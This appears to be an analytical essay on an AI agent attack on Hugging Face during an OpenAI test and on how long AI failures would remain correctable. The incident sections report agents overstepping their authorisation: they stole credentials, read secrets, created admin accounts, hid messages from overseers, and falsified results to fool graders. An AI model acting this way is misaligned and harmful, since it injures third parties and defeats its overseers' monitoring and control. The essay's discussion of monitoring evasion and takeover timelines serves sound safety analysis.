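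Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. On 27 June, staff correctly traced a security alert to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but decided to let the test continue.

When the server crashed a week later, the security team treated it as a break-in. The team removed the agents' access, blocked the flaw they had used and rebuilt the server. According to OpenAI, rebuilding the server erased the message board only as a side effect, because the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed. Other staff had seen the agents' messages, but the people who acted didn't understand what had been going on.

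The clean-up also left the model unchanged. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was trained while the earlier board existed. Serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and the training had rewarded them. Wiping the server deleted the messages, but the model still tended to look for ways to send them, and agents found another way within about a day of the restart.

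### The second break-in at OpenAI

The outside investigation did not cover the events of 19 July, so they are harder to check. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The agents then gained control of a group of research computers. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

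In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a later OpenAI account in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The technical report adds that some of the agents that day were copies of a third model. They regained high-level access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Ending the first group of agents therefore had not fully reversed their gains.

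Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, the first alert on 19 July would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when staff investigated the alert and misjudged how serious the behaviour was.

OpenAI's final clean-up was much more thorough. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every use of the research model's family, but it found another version still running on 29 July. The oversight was small, but a search across the whole internet would be far harder than this one, in which OpenAI had a list of its own computers and knew of nothing hiding from it.

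### What changed afterwards

The months after the attack are a test of Carlsmith's corrective feedback loop, and the clearest response came from OpenAI itself. It locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company was therefore willing to delay valuable work to correct the problem. It also began to require automated monitoring of models' reasoning during all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

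OpenAI says it made these changes partly to prepare for the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it might have made some of them even without the attack.

OpenAI has evidence that better safeguards would have helped. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this attack, so the result shows little about how well the monitoring would catch a different one. OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the first login details and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. But seven agents would have had much less help from one another.

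Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the results of some actions, in what looked like small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, so the two accounts appear to conflict on how far the tampering reached. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to fool people. But an AI that wanted to deceive its developer could use similar methods.

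METR and Redwood later tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood on 21 July. METR reported several ways an agent could have evaded that monitoring in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Soares had worried that a laboratory would respond to a dangerous AI by retraining it until the visible problem went away. OpenAI is retraining its models, but it is also isolating them better and letting outsiders look for weaknesses, which is a stronger response than the one he feared.

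California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). The case is too recent to have changed much, but it could make poor containment expensive for other developers too.

The attack's link to the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is less certain. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded information from both companies. The inquiry began in the summer and also covers privacy policies and possible harm to consumers. The attack probably made the inquiry more urgent, but there is no good evidence that it caused it.

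Two later international measures would be useful in another attack like July's, but they may have had other causes. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Anthropic also decided in November to delay training its next model, but its chief executive said no incident had prompted the decision.

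The feedback loop therefore worked best inside the company where the failure occurred. Four months later, the attack had not clearly led to any binding industry-wide rule.

### Whether the agents were "rogue"

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Alabama's attorney general called it an "AI lab leak" that showed fears about the technology were "not just theoretical", according to The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026). Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, call it the most severe example of misalignment so far, emphasising how many agents cooperated, how long they persisted and how much effort they put into tampering with evidence.

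Other writers think language like "rogue" gives the wrong impression. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the word the day after OpenAI's announcement, as did many other journalists. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* replies that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them permitted. Willison calls the incident an accidental attack. OpenAI had told the models to hack software, turned off safeguards, given them tasks that may have been impossible and left them a way out.

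The two sides disagree more about what "rogue" implies than about the facts. There is strong evidence that the agents went rogue in the sense of knowingly doing what their developer had not authorised, because many of them reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. But the evidence is against the idea that they had a plan of their own to escape human control. By the definitions used here, they were misaligned and sought power, but only for a limited purpose.

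The critics are right that the word can make OpenAI sound like a bystander, whereas California's lawsuit depends on the claim that the company should have foreseen the attack. But OpenAI's mistakes don't make the agents' behaviour harmless, since any dangerous AI would be trained by somebody and escape through somebody's poor security. An attack with ordinary causes could also happen again more easily, because other developers accidentally set impossible tasks and run software with unknown flaws.

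### METR's review of Anthropic

The July attack went no further partly because the agents' aims were small and partly because Hugging Face could still lock them out. METR examined what keeps the risk low at Anthropic in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low.

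METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or its training of the models' aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

This matters for whether AI power-seeking would stay limited, fail or be reversed. A model with safe aims could remain safe as it became more capable, and good safeguards might keep working for some time. Limited capability can't be relied on in the same way, because developers are working to make models more capable. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared to outsiders.

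## How long failures would remain correctable

If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, as METR believes, that protection will weaken as the models improve. People will then depend on being able to correct failures. The correctable period begins when AI can first do very great harm and ends when people can no longer stop it. People might learn from several disasters if this period lasted many years, but they might not have time to learn from the first if it lasted a few months.

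### Soares's narrow band

Nate Soares expects the correctable period to be short because he thinks only a narrow band of ability separates its beginning from its end. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would need little further improvement before it could kill everyone. (He thinks a trillion dollars isn't that much these days, and is willing to use ten trillion instead.)

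Soares's main reason is that small improvements in the quality of thinking can greatly increase what it achieves. An AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a deadly microscopic machine doesn't have a machine that is 90% as deadly. He also says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. AI might take years to go from the level of a rat to that of a monkey in some field, and then take only a weekend to pass the level that matters.

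Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing, but he doubted the general rule. Although a machine either flies or doesn't, the first powered planes in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and engineers needed years to build one that could cross the Atlantic. He expected researchers, helped by weaker AI, to have years to study systems capable enough to show the real problems. He also expected delays between building a system and giving it much power, since an army, for example, wouldn't put all its nuclear weapons under the control of the first advanced AI it could get.

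The width of the band between harmless and unstoppable AI probably depends on how an AI would do its damage. Soares's argument is most convincing for new weapons, where one working design could take an AI from one end to the other. Carlsmith found takeover scenarios harder to construct if the AI had to rely on persuasion, economic growth or captured conventional weapons, especially without an unlimited ability to hack. An AI that wrecked the world's payment systems might do a trillion dollars of damage and still be far from controlling any army. But the same AI might soon learn to design weapons, so a wide band for cyberattacks wouldn't guarantee a long time to correct failures.

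### Width divided by speed

The length of the period also depends on how fast AI improves:

correctable period = width of the band / speed of progress.

The width of the band can be measured in months of progress at a fixed pace, such as the 2025 average. If the band is 24 months wide and AI keeps to that pace, a response that takes 12 months arrives in time. At four times the pace, AI crosses the band in 6 months, and the same response comes 6 months too late.

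| Width, in months of progress at the 2025 pace | Speed compared with 2025 | Correctable period | A 12-month response arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | The same | 24 months | In time |
| 24 | Twice as fast | 12 months | Only just in time |
| 24 | Four times as fast | 6 months | 6 months late |
| 24 | The same at first, then doubling every 6 months | 11.5 months | About 2 weeks late |
| 6 | The same | 6 months | 6 months late |
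| 60 | Four times as fast | 15 months | In time |

A narrow band and fast progress are separate reasons for concern. Someone who rejects Soares's argument may still expect failures to remain correctable only briefly, because AI is improving quickly.

These figures also hold only if people start to respond as soon as AI can do great harm. If they wait for a disaster, and the first one comes 4 months into a 12-month period, they have 8 months left. Soares thinks faster progress might determine whether what he calls the endgame lasts three months or three years, but that humanity's chances depend much more on how well prepared people are when it begins.

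### Signs that progress has sped up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at first, and a newer version in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system.

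AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack on Hugging Face, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to hold for "a lot longer".

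The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have. AISI switched off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with these advantages, so the improvement between models is real.

Changes in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, also suggest faster progress. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on some of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and at a rate of about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

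That doesn't mean AI capabilities are improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader capability indices show no matching change, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The jump may also have been a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once.

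Some forecasters now expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed, and even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

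Their main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. METR thought 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

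A model that was so wrong about November may also be wrong about 2027. The group has made the opposite mistake before, by predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

METR's estimate for Anthropic may reflect a single speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have been later to get the same benefit from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, also found faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no speed-up.

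A single doubling in the pace of AI development would halve the correctable period, and repeated doublings would keep shortening it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks either is possible. He considers METR's findings moderate evidence that AI could keep accelerating its own development, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Even a fourfold speed-up would be a serious problem, because it would cut a correctable period of 24 months to 6.

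Progress may also have sped up only in some kinds of work. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the measure that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on these conditions. If so, AI may be improving more slowly at tasks that developers don't train it for.

Slower growth in other inputs could give institutions more time. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of their scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected the transition to come even later because they thought growth in training compute and human labour would slow. But that estimate left out any help from AI, which is the main reason they shortened their forecasts in November.

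### Why the width remains unknown

All this evidence is about how fast AI is progressing or what it can do. AISI measures whether a model can break into a particular network, but not whether the owners could then remove it. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows what level of loss corresponds to a trillion dollars of damage. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are about AI's ability to do research and other expert work. An AI could do all that work and still depend on people for electricity and repairs.

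The range of AI capabilities at which failures would remain correctable depends on people as well as AI. The same system might be unstoppable in a world without backups or emergency plans, but manageable in a better prepared one. Researchers can't find the top of this range by waiting for an AI to reach it, because by then nobody could stop the AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a September warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In November, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems could potentially take over within 6–12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

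Amodei's range runs from March to September 2027 and Christiano's from May to November. The two-month gap between them would support Soares if it showed how quickly AI might cross most of the band. But it may mean very little, because the ranges are different people's warnings about what could happen, not estimates of when it will.

### How quickly governments and companies respond

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It came into force 39 months later, in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. California was faster, but still took almost two years. After the governor vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, Wiener introduced a less strict one, SB 53, in January 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

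If the band is 24 months wide, a law that takes 12 months would be in time at the 2025 pace but not at four times that pace. A law that takes 39 months would be too late at either pace. Lawmakers would probably move faster after a catastrophe, and governments could use emergency powers they already have. Lawmakers could also pass laws in advance that would take effect only if a disaster occurred.

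Companies can act sooner. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the effect of waiting before using new models for research.

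| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
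| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The waits have a larger effect than the pretraining delay because they recur with each new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he wants AI companies to stop the car instead.

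A delay before AI can do great harm postpones the start and end of the correctable period equally, so people get more time to prepare but no more time to respond. To lengthen the period, developers would have to keep progress slow during it. Anthropic's six-week delay will probably end too soon for that, but a permanent waiting period might help.

### How better defences could widen the band

Improving defences can lengthen the correctable period without slowing AI. As people get better at containing AI, a system needs more ability to become unstoppable, so the top of the band rises. Suppose the band starts 24 months wide, measured in progress at the 2025 pace, and AI improves at four times that pace. AI would cross the band in 6 months if defences stayed the same, but in 12 if better defences raised the top by two months' worth of progress every month. If defences raised the top as fast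 as AI improved, AI would never reach it.

Some defences are improving quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in its tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and they may do little against a model that attacks on its own initiative.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A bank with a large security team may do so within days, while a small hospital may take months.

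Automation could narrow the band by making an AI less dependent on people. If it narrowed the band in the same example by one month every month, AI would cross it in less than five months.
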